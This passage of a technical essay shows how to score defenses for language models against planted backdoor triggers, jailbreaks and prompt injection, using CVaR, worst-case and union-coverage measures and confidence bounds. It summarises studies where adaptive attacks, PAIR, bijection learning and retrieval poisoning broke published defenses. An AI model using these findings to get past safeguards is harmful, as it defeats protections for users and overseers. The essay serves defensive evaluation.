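The order of the steps matters because pooling all the passes and failures first would give both defenses p = 5% and the scores in A's column. VaR does even worse because it ranks A ahead of B. Nineteen of A's twenty triggers have a success rate of zero, so A's 95% VaR is 0%, compared with 5% for B.

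The same calculation separates RepGuard and DeCE, the two real defenses with nearly equal means. Over the worst three of the six attacks that Zeng and colleagues ran, RepGuard's average score is about 95% or more, while DeCE's is at most 68%.

Defense B has a lower CVaR than A in every row of the table except the first, yet B is the worse defense against a persistent attacker who holds one random trigger. The table misses this because it uses the success rate for a single try. Suppose the loss for each trigger is instead the chance of at least one success in fifty independent tries. Under B, that loss is 92% for every trigger. Under A, it is still 100% for one trigger and zero for the others. CVaR at α = 0.90 is then 50% for A and 92% for B, while at α = 0.95 it is 100% for A and still 92% for B. A tail measure is useful only if it summarizes the relevant loss, so the tester has to decide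 on the number of tries before choosing α.

### CVaR as a reweighted average

CVaR has a second, equivalent form, which mathematicians call its dual. Suppose trigger i has weight wᵢ in the test and success rate rᵢ. Then

CVaR_α is the maximum of Σ qᵢrᵢ over all new weights qᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ wᵢ / (1 − α).

In words, an opponent may change the mix of triggers to make the average as bad as possible, but may not raise any trigger's weight by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − α). Each of the twenty triggers starts with a weight of 5%. At α = 0.90 the factor is ten, so against Defense A the opponent can put 50% of the weight on the surviving trigger, which gives a score of 50%. At α = 0.95 the factor is twenty, and the opponent can put all the weight on that trigger.

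CVaR is therefore useful when some triggers may be more common in real use than in the test, a problem that the mean handles badly. If no trigger's share of triggered inputs grows by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − α), the average success rate in use cannot exceed CVaR_α. In the earlier case, the share of A's surviving trigger grew tenfold, from 5% to 50% of triggered inputs, and the real failure rate of 50% equaled the CVaR at α = 0.90.

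As α approaches 1, the limit on the weights loosens and CVaR rises toward the maximum. With finitely many triggers, it reaches the maximum at some α below 1, as soon as wᵢ / (1 − α) is at least 1 for the worst trigger. With a thousand equally weighted triggers, this happens at α = 0.999. At α = 0.95, the worst trigger's weight could grow only from 0.1% to 2%, so a single trigger that always works might add just two percentage points to the score. An attacker who knows that trigger can put it in every request, raising its weight from 0.1% to 100%. Levels like 0.95 therefore suit gradual changes in how people use a model better than deliberate attacks.

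No choice of α makes CVaR count a trigger that has zero weight, because any multiple of zero is zero. If a test of Mada's coding models included only web application files, the CVaR would be 0% at every α.

### Spectral measures

CVaR gives equal weight to every case in the tail and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure replaces this sharp cutoff with a weighting function σ:

ρ(L) = ∫₀¹ σ(u) × VaR_u(L) du,

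where σ is never negative, never decreases as u rises, and integrates to 1. The integral runs over all the levels u, from the best cases to the worst. With σ(u) = 1 everywhere, the result is the mean. With σ equal to zero below α and 1 / (1 − α) above it, the result is CVaR. Every measure of this type is coherent.

A gentle choice is σ(u) = 2u, which rises steadily from the best case to the worst. Across twenty equally weighted triggers, the worst one has a weight of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, about twice the 5% it has in the mean. Defense A scores 9.75% and Defense B 5%. This ranks B first, as CVaR does, but every trigger still contributes to the score.

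### Uses in language models and agents

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses 95% CVaR to compare eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judge each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. *SHARP* combines the four ratings into a harm score H between 0 and 1 and takes −log(1 − H) as the loss. Raising H from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds as much loss as raising it from 0 to 0.9.

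They needed the logarithm because the plain score saturated. For ten of the eleven models, the CVaR of H was between 0.96 and 0.998, which leaves little room to distinguish them. On the log scale, it ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. Saturation is worse for pass/fail losses, where CVaR stops at 100%.

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that average scores hide large differences in the tail, but their results support this only weakly, since anyone choosing among the eleven models would have done nearly as well with the average. The models rank in the same order by mean and by CVaR, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Those two have nearly identical means, 0.463 and 0.449, and their CVaRs differ by 8%. Every pair of models with a twofold gap in CVaR also has at least a 2.8-fold gap in the mean.

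Together, the mean and CVaR show how concentrated each model's harm is. The worst 5% of prompts contribute 0.05 × CVaR to the mean, which is about half of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model in the comparison, thus had the most concentrated failures. If defenses against hidden behaviors follow the same pattern, the average will be least informative for the best defenses. The study can't show whether they do, because its prompts contained no planted triggers.

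The ranking stayed highly stable when Abhishek and colleagues changed α to 0.90 or 0.975. When they resampled the prompts, 80% of the model pairs differed reliably in CVaR. They recommend sorting models into tiers instead of ranking adjacent models. They drew only one response per prompt and had no human labels to check the judges, some of which were also models under test.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the tail measure part of the defense. Before an AI agent takes a step, such as calling a software tool, the system samples several possible outcomes and gives each a harm score, using fixed rules and a second scorer that considers context. It then computes a spectral measure of these scores. If the result exceeds what remains of a safety budget for the whole task, the system rejects the step and tries another. After several rejections, it gives a safe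 fallback answer and stops. Each risky step uses up part of the budget, which makes later checks stricter.

The researchers tested the defense on four large models. Under backdoor attacks, the mean ASR fell from 85.2% to 35.2%, compared with 63.6% for the best rival defense. They also tested direct prompt injection (in the user's own prompt) and indirect prompt injection (in material the agent retrieves). In addition, they tested a version of the defense that used an ordinary average of the costs instead of the tail measure.

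| Mean ASR over four models | No defense | Full defense | Ordinary average instead of tail measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 76.9% | 45.2% | 78.9% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 48.6% | 29.7% | 46.8% |

Almost all of the benefit disappeared without the tail measure. This could be partly because an average is lower than a tail measure of the same costs, so if the budget stayed the same, the check became more lenient. A more lenient check should also have interfered less with ordinary work, but on three of the four models the agent completed fewer tasks when no attack was present. The tail measure therefore probably helped by picking out the right steps, not only by blocking more of them.

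Pan and colleagues still report mean success rates, which don't show whether the remaining 35% of successful backdoor attacks were spread evenly, as under Defense B, or came from a few triggers that the defense hardly affected.

CVaR can also be a training target. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training models to give responses people prefer. That method maximizes the average reward, so very good responses can make up for very bad ones. Chaudhary and colleagues instead began with full batches of examples and gradually restricted training to those with the lowest rewards. They trained the small models GPT-2 and GPT-J to complete movie reviews positively and to continue toxic text without toxicity. With GPT-2, their method did better than the usual one across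 the whole range of prompts, with the largest gain on the riskiest. The method can improve only the bad cases that turn up in training, so, like a test, it would miss a trigger that its prompts don't include.

### Noise in the tail

A tail average uses few observations. With 901 prompts, the tail contains 45 at α = 0.95 and only nine at α = 0.99. The problem is worse for a check that must run before every step of an agent. With fewer than twenty samples at α = 0.95, Pan and colleagues' estimate is just the highest sampled cost.

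Luck biases the estimate upward, as it does a worst-trigger score. For Defense B, the measured CVaR at α = 0.90 averages about 10.5% with 50 prompts per trigger and about 6.6% with 500. Even with 50 prompts, the error is too small to hide the gap between B and A, which scores 50%. When the gap is smaller, the tester can use half of the prompts to find the worst triggers and the other half to measure their success rates. This removes the bias from luck, though it can underestimate the true CVaR if the tester picks the wrong triggers from the first half. Estimating how high the failure rate could still be after a given number of tests requires a confidence bound.

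A single mistaken rating also affects the average of 45 prompts twenty times as much as the average of 901, so judge errors are magnified. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of a clean model's outputs, the 95% CVaR of the pooled results is 0.01 / 0.05 = 20%, so a person should check the flagged outputs here too.

A few extreme results barely move VaR, so someone worried about noise might prefer it. In 2016, however, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall in its market risk rules. It did so mainly because VaR does not capture the size of losses beyond the threshold, so a bank could take on a small chance of an enormous loss without having to hold more capital. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that when losses follow a normal distribution, both measures equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard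 deviation. That multiple is about 2.33 for both 99% VaR and 97.5% expected shortfall, so the switch made a large difference to banks whose losses were rare and extreme but almost none to banks with ordinary risks.

The regulators kept VaR for backtesting, which compares forecasts with actual losses, because counting the days on which losses exceed a threshold is simpler than checking a forecast of the average size of those losses. A developer could likewise score a defense with CVaR, then check the score after release by counting failures above some severity.

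### Choosing the level and the weights

The choice of α can change which defense scores better. Defense A scores 100% at α = 0.95 but 20% at α = 0.75. A defense that leaves five of the twenty triggers at 40% and removes the rest scores 40% at both values. A developer who picked α after seeing the results could make either defense look better.

One remedy is to publish the score at every level, as in the table for A and B. If one defense scores at least as well as the other at every α, the choice of α cannot reverse the ranking. Neither can the choice of spectral measure, since each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. If each defense scores better at some levels, the dual form can help a developer choose α. A developer who thinks that no trigger's share of triggered inputs could grow more than fivefold after release should use α = 0.80, because 1 / (1 − 0.80) = 5.

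The weights are harder to defend than the level. Equal weights are only a convention, and nobody knows how often people will use a secret trigger. A tester can calculate the score under several sets of weights and report the highest. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2021) develops measures of this kind for finance, including several versions of Max-ES, the maximum expected shortfall over a set of scenarios. For Easley and Farquhar's coding model, whose trigger is the year 2025, one scenario could put 2024 in every prompt and another 2025. The second would expose the behavior even if the tester thought that scenario unlikely, but only if someone had thought to include it.

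Testers can also lower the score by accident. Suppose a tester adds twenty more triggers to the set, perhaps minor variants of old ones, and Defense A blocks them all. The one trigger that still works now makes up 2.5% of the set instead of 5%, so A's CVaR at α = 0.95 falls from 100% to 50%. The model is no safer, and the highest success rate of any trigger is still 100%.

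## Scoring by the worst attack in a declared family

The tester declares an attack family, meaning a set of attacks or triggers with their settings and budgets, and reports the highest success rate in that family. An attacker with several attacks will use the one that works, so on the worst-case view this rate should be the defense's score. Unlike CVaR, it doesn't fall when the tester pads the test set with blocked triggers.

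In *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for testing image classifiers, Goodfellow (2018) argued for scoring a defense by the worst attack and criticized papers that listed its error rate under many attacks. In his made-up example, the rates are 3%, 11% and 99%. Any sensible attacker would choose the attack that succeeds 99% of the time, but a reader might conclude from the list that the defense usually works.

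Most research on worst-case scoring concerns jailbreaks, prompt injection and altered images, but the same calculation applies to hidden behaviors, with triggers in place of attacks.

### Best success rate and union coverage

"The worst case over a family" can mean either of two numbers. The best ASR is the highest success rate of any single attack. Union coverage is the share of test prompts on which at least one attack succeeds. In this small example, 1 marks a success:

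| Prompt | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The mean ASR is 40%, the best ASR is 60% and the union coverage is 80%. If s(a, i) is 1 when attack a succeeds on prompt i, and there are M prompts, then

best ASR = the maximum over a of (1/M) Σᵢ s(a, i),

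union coverage = (1/M) Σᵢ of the maximum over a of s(a, i).

Best ASR averages each attack's success over prompts and then takes the maximum, while union coverage takes the maximum over attacks for each prompt and then averages. The two can differ greatly. Goodfellow considers n attacks that each succeed on a different one of n prompts. The best ASR is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, but union coverage is 100% because every prompt has an attack that succeeds on it.

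The best ASR fits an attacker who must choose one attack and use it on every prompt, while union coverage fits one who can try every attack on each prompt and see which works. Goodfellow lists situations in which union coverage overstates what an attacker can do: the service bans accounts that make suspicious attempts, the attacker has little time, or the model's outputs are random, so an attack that worked once may fail when repeated. Bans don't stop an attacker who can experiment privately on a copy of the model. Whoever planted a backdoor already knows its trigger, so the relevant number for that attacker is that trigger's success rate.

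The earlier Defense A, with its one surviving trigger, has a best ASR of 100% and a union coverage of 100%. Defense B, with every trigger at 5%, has a best ASR of 5% and a union coverage of 64%. B is better on both measures, by 95 percentage points on best ASR and 36 on union coverage.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends union coverage partly because it settles the common case where one defense does better against attack X and another does better against attack Y. Readers can't calculate union coverage from a list of success rates, however. They can only tell that it lies between the highest rate and the sum of the rates, and those limits can be far apart.

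### How much the choice matters

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured both numbers for jailbreaks. One attack, bijection learning, disguises requests in a code. They ran 36 variants of it, combining six values for each of two settings, on the same 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union coverage | Variant sensitivity |
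|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

The last column is the variant sensitivity measure (VSM), which Maple and colleagues define as

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 when all variants do equally well and close to 1 when only one of many works. Reporting only the best variant against Mistral-7B would give a figure five times the average but miss 19 of the 100 requests that some variant could unlock. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 36 success rates add up to 97%, so the rates alone show only that the union was between 17% and 97%.

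The VSM has the same weakness as the mean, because it depends on how many useless variants the tester includes. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 variants never succeeded. Leaving them out would raise the mean to 27% and lower the VSM to 0.66, without changing the best ASR or the union coverage.

High union coverage doesn't prove that different variants work on different requests, because running 36 variants also means making 36 tries. If the variants had succeeded independently at their measured rates, their union coverage on Llama-3.1-8B would have been about 64%. It was 43%, so the variants tended to succeed on the same requests. Maple and colleagues ran each variant once per request, so we can't tell from their data how many more requests the best variant alone would have unlocked in 36 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a similar control, in which a new jailbreak scored on its best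 of K tries must beat K plain repetitions of the request.

Results for another attack, PAIR, suggest that the control matters. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR with three templates (standing instructions for the model that rewrites the prompt) and up to three rounds of rewriting. On Mistral-7B, trying all three templates for one round each unlocked 48% of the requests, while using a single template for three rounds unlocked more, between 53% and 69% depending on the template. Together, the three templates unlocked 88% at three rounds each, but that took nine rounds per request.

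For image classifiers, the distinction has mattered much less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that the worst single attack often comes very close to the union. In the main results of *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the union of four attacks never exceeds the best single attack by more than about two percentage points. In Maple and colleagues' experiments, the gap was 18 to 33 points. The gap is probably smaller for image classifiers because each of the strongest image attacks searches thoroughly on every image, which leaves little for the others to add, whereas a jailbreak variant gets a few tries and often fails by chance.

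### A guard that stops one family and not another

Union coverage and best ASR both depend on which attacks the family contains, because a safeguard can do very well against one kind of attack and badly against another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna-7B, one at a time and together. It attacked each arrangement with 100 harmful requests and repeated the whole search three times. The two attack families were a genetic search, which recombines stock sentences around the request, and a search in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompt.

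The strongest safeguard was a guard model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe.

| | Genetic search | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Success against the guard | 3% | 19% |
| Reduction | 96% | 13% |

A developer who tested only the genetic search could report that the guard cuts the attack success rate by 96%. The guard made little difference against the other family, the language-model attacker. The percentages are rough, since the searches against the guard may have benefited from prompts found without it, but the gap between 3% for the genetic search and 19% for the language-model attacker is well beyond chance. Of 300 attempts, 55 got past the guard only with the language-model attacker, six only with the genetic search, and three with both. At least one of the two families therefore succeeded on 64 attempts, or 21%.

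The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the language-model attacker only 24. Against the other six safeguards, the language-model attacker succeeded 7% to 24% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% for the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed draw no conclusion from this gap, because the language-model attacker may have had too few tries. The number of tries can't explain the result for the guard, where the language-model attacker did better with a thirtieth as many. But with 720 tries, it might have succeeded well over 19% of the time.

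Another of their safeguards, a filter for improbable text, blocked every prompt that ended in a garbled string but none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences.

The family also has to include attacks on the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the six safeguards other than the guard and estimated a 47% attack success rate by counting the requests on which all six had failed when attacked separately. When they attacked the combined system directly, the rate was 57%.

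### Adaptive attacks

The developer of a defense usually chooses the attacks used to test it, and may have designed the defense with those attacks in mind. Security researchers therefore ask for adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defense works and is limited only by the stated threat model. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. If the developer then changes the defense, the attacker gets to adapt again.

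The case for this rule comes largely from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning, and counted an image as a failure if any of the four succeeded. Of the 49 defended models they tested from recent papers, all but one classified a smaller share of images correctly than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight, including one that fell from 64% to zero. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

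Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that even a good fixed test isn't enough. By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The researchers picked thirteen such defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tuned to each defense.

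The same thing happened with defenses for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% under a standard set of fixed attacks to above 95%. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors don't explain the rise. They name backdoor defenses as another area where simple variants of known attacks have repeatedly broken published work.

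They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favors the humans because it combines the successes of many people but counts those of only one algorithm. It still proves that the automated search missed attacks that existed.

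*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in a three-layer defense for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, where an attacker can plant false documents. It tests the defense with 100 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, first against a published attack and then against an attacker who knew how the defense worked.

| | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Higher of the two |
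|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defense | 79% | 56% | 79% |
| Natural Questions, with defense | 1% | 62% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, no defense | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| HotpotQA, with defense | 10% | 85% | 85% |

Against the fixed attack on Natural Questions, the defense cut the success rate by 99%. Against the adaptive attack, it did not lower the success rate on either collection, and it raised the rate slightly on Natural Questions. Comparing the highest success rates with and without the defense is a fairer measure of its benefit. An attacker facing the undefended system would use the fixed attack and succeed 79% of the time, while one facing the defense would switch to the adaptive attack and succeed 62% of the time. That is a reduction of 22%, and the same calculation for HotpotQA gives 4%. Even these figures may overstate the benefit, because the adaptive attacker used no optimization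 and wrote no new false text. Mohanty and colleagues say they have not established the worst case.

### How strong the adaptive attack was

A high success rate under an adaptive attack shows that the defense fails, but a low one could mean either that the defense is good or that the attack was poor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defense that operates outside the model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. An attacker who knows the defense could still use the standard attack, so 2.6% can't be the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that their low number may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

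*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections for each defense, also did worse than the fixed attack against some weak defenses, because its rules forbid reusing a known injection. A tester should therefore keep the old attacks in the family and add the adaptive ones.

A defense's score can change greatly with the strength of the attack. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injections, and with GPT-4o-mini measured success rates of 0% for the fixed attack and 28% for its own adaptive attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its adaptive attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% in a different setup. These numbers are all correct, but a reader who sees only "PIGuard, adaptive attack" can't tell which to expect.

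A worst-case score also depends on the underlying model. *AutoDojo*'s fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any defense tested on that model would appear nearly perfect. A worst-case score should therefore be reported with the attack success rate on the undefended model.

The choice of test cases also affects the score. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defenses with low attack success rates under fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, had rates of up to 50% under adaptive ones. It tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so some of the increase may come from the selection of cases.

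### Attacks outside the family

Apart from sampling and judge errors, the highest success rate in a family is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. It sets no upper limit on how well an attack outside the family might do. Nasr and colleagues state as a rule for evaluators that a test can fail to prove that a defense is broken, but can't prove that it is robust.

This is a severe limitation for planted backdoors. Against Khilar's model, a family of a million guessed phrases would almost certainly score zero on both best ASR and union coverage, even though the true trigger works nearly every time. Adaptive attacks help when the search gets some signal of progress, such as a partly compliant answer, but a trigger that does nothing until the whole phrase is present gives no such signal.

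A worst-case score is therefore much stronger evidence when it is high than when it is low. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red teaming as measurement from red teaming as "existence proof". One confirmed success shows that a failure is possible, whatever family the attack belongs to, and people can act on it without knowing the success rate.

### Budget, exposure and severity

A worst-case score also rises with the attacker's budget. In the PAIR experiments on Mistral-7B, the best template succeeded on 24% of requests after one round, 47% after two and 69% after three. Union coverage never falls as the tester adds attacks. If a model's outputs are random and every prompt has some chance of eliciting a failure, union coverage approaches 100% for any defense as the number of tries increases. A worst-case score is therefore meaningless without a stated budget, and two defenses are comparable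 only if the attackers had similar resources.

Researchers disagree about how large the budget should be. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit, in order to test whether each defense works at all, and they argue that a defense that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster provides no real security. That seems right for a bank's software. But for a service that faces mostly casual attackers, a defense that lengthens an attack from a minute to a day could prevent nearly all the harm. Nasr and colleagues also grant that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

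The worst case can also be the wrong target when no one is choosing the most successful trigger. If users meet a trigger by accident, such as a date or a file type, how often they encounter it matters as much as how often it succeeds. The worst-case score also leaves out severity. A defense that lets a harmless trigger through every time has a best ASR of 100%, so it looks worse than one that lets a catastrophic trigger through half the time. A tester can fix this by taking the maximum of success times severity, but then has to estimate severity, as the defenders of expected harm do.

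Very strong attacks cause a further problem, since a family that includes an attack no defense can resist gives every defense the same terrible score. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended image classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Defenses had made progress on average over the 180 attacks, but against its worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. To keep the ranking informative, Dai and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that any model is known to achieve under it, and then take the lowest ratio:

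worst-case competitiveness = 100 × the minimum over attacks of (the model's accuracy / the best known accuracy).

A model's accuracy under an attack can be scored as a percentage of the best accuracy that any known defense achieves against that attack. A model with 10% accuracy scores 83 if the best known is 12%, and a model with 40% accuracy scores 50 if the best known is 80%. Low scores identify weaknesses that developers know how to fix. The score is less suitable for a release decision, because a model can score high against an attack that defeats every known defense, and that attack still does harm.

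### The upward bias of a maximum

Even with a well-chosen family, the highest measured success rate tends to exceed the true highest rate by chance, as in the earlier example of a worst-trigger score. This bias grows with the number of attacks and shrinks with the number of tests per attack.

| Attacks, all with a true rate of 5% | Average highest rate, 100 tests each | Average highest rate, 1,000 tests each |
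|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 11.2% | 6.8% |

Scoring by the worst attack penalizes thorough testers. A developer who tries 100 attacks will report a higher score than one who tries 20, even if their models are equally safe. Developers can therefore lower their scores by testing fewer attacks.

The bias is largest when many attacks have similar success rates and small when one succeeds far more often than the rest. Defense A's surviving trigger works every time, so chance doesn't inflate its score. Among Maple and colleagues' variants, the two best on Llama-3.1-8B both scored 17% on 100 requests, and the next scored 13%. The standard error on 17% is about four percentage points, so either of the top two could easily score lower if rerun. The gap between 81% on Mistral-7B and 17% on Llama-3.1-8B is too large to be due to chance.

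Sampling luck affects union coverage differently. An attacker who tries all twenty attacks on a prompt gets twenty chances, so the union is a fair estimate of that attacker's success rate, provided that the judge makes no mistakes. It is misleading if read as the success rate of a single attack.

Picking the most striking of several results inflates other statistics too. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each experiment three times. They calculate that reporting only the most significant of the three comparisons would have roughly tripled the false positive rate, so they pooled the repetitions into one test.

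### Making a worst-case score usable

The tester should declare the family of attacks and the budget before seeing the results. The declaration should specify the attacks and their settings, the number of tries per prompt, what the attacker knows about the defense, and what feedback the attacker gets. The attacker's knowledge alone can matter a good deal. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defense that relies on a hidden check, their search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge. For adaptive attacks, the tester can define the family by a procedure instead of a list, for example as every prompt that a given search program can find in 720 tries.

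Retesting the worst attack on new prompts removes the upward bias, as it does for CVaR. With twenty attacks and 100 tests of each, the retest adds only 100 tests to the original 2,000. If several attacks have similar success rates, the tester should retest all of them, because the true worst may have ranked second or third by chance. When outputs are random, repeated runs can also improve the initial choice. For defenses with a random component, Croce and Hein chose the attack with the best average result on each image over five runs, which prevents one lucky success from determining the choice.

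Maple and colleagues mainly recommend publishing the whole distribution: the success rate of every variant, the best, the mean, the VSM and the union coverage. They expect testers to report every variant they ran, but not to try every possible one. This takes little extra work, since anyone who reports a best variant has already run the others.

The full grid of prompts by attacks, with the number of tries in each cell, is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can use it to compute a weighted mean if they expect ordinary use, CVaR if they worry about a shift in use, and the highest ASR or the union if they expect a determined attacker. They can also drop attacks that seem unrealistic and see whether the ranking of two defenses changes.

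## What a finite number of tests can show

If no attack gets through in testing, a defense's average attack success rate (ASR), tail score and worst-case score are all zero, whether the tester ran 20 tests or two million. People who want the score to reflect that difference would report an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which falls as the number of clean tests grows. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 outputs from a fine-tuned model typically contain no failures, "but zero is not a rate", so the tester can't say whether the fine-tuning made failures rarer. The same problem arises with ordinary software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that someone who repairs a bug may still have to certify how often the repaired program fails.

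### From zero failures to a bound

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests. The chance that the tester sees no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, a run of 520 tests without a failure would happen only 0.5% of the time, so a tester who gets one has good reason to reject a rate that high. At a rate of 0.1%, it would happen 59% of the time, so the same result is no reason to reject 0.1%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

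(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Tests, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

For a service with a million requests a day, 520 clean tests are compatible with as many as 5,700 failures a day, and three million clean tests are compatible with at most about one. The row for 50 tests applies to the earlier example, in which a tester ran each of twenty triggers on 50 prompts. If a trigger never worked in 50 tries, its true success rate could still be 5.8%, so the tester can't distinguish a removed trigger from one that Defense B left with a 5% success rate.

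The 95% means that if the true rate is above the bound, a result this good happens less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

When a test turns up a few failures, the standard method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate p at which x or fewer failures in n tests would have a 5% chance:

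Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. With x = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which gives the zero-failure bound again. The lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would have a 5% chance. Someone who wants 95% confidence in both ends together uses 2.5% for each, which raises the zero-failure bound to about 3.7/n.

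| Failures in 1,000 tests | Measured rate | 95% upper bound (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the interval to a single prompt, where it bounds the elicitation probability. They saw no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, and the bounds jumped as harmful outputs appeared. A tester therefore has an incentive to stop while the bound is low. Someone who recalculates the bound after every test, and stops as soon as it is low enough, will report a bound that is too low more than 5% of the time. The tester should fix the number of tests in advance or use a method that allows for repeated checks.

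Showing that a defense lowered a failure rate takes many more tests than showing that the rate is below some limit. If 299 tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 tests with the defense and another 3,700 without it. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives only a 23% chance of detecting that drop.

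### The unit of sampling

These formulas depend on the number of independent tests, which may be far smaller than the number of prompts in a test of hidden behaviors. Suppose a tester runs a defended model on 10,000 prompts, 2,000 for each of five triggers, and sees no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the average success rate of those five triggers, but the bound for any one trigger, based on its 2,000 prompts, is 0.15%.

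Neither bound covers untested triggers. If each trigger either always works or never does, it again counts as only one observation for a claim about triggers in general. If a share s of all triggers still work after the defense, the chance that five randomly drawn triggers all fail is (1 − s)⁵. The 95% upper bound on s is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Lowering that bound requires testing more triggers, because even ten million prompts spread over the same five would leave it at 45%.

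| Triggers tested, none still working | 95% upper bound on the share of triggers that survive |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

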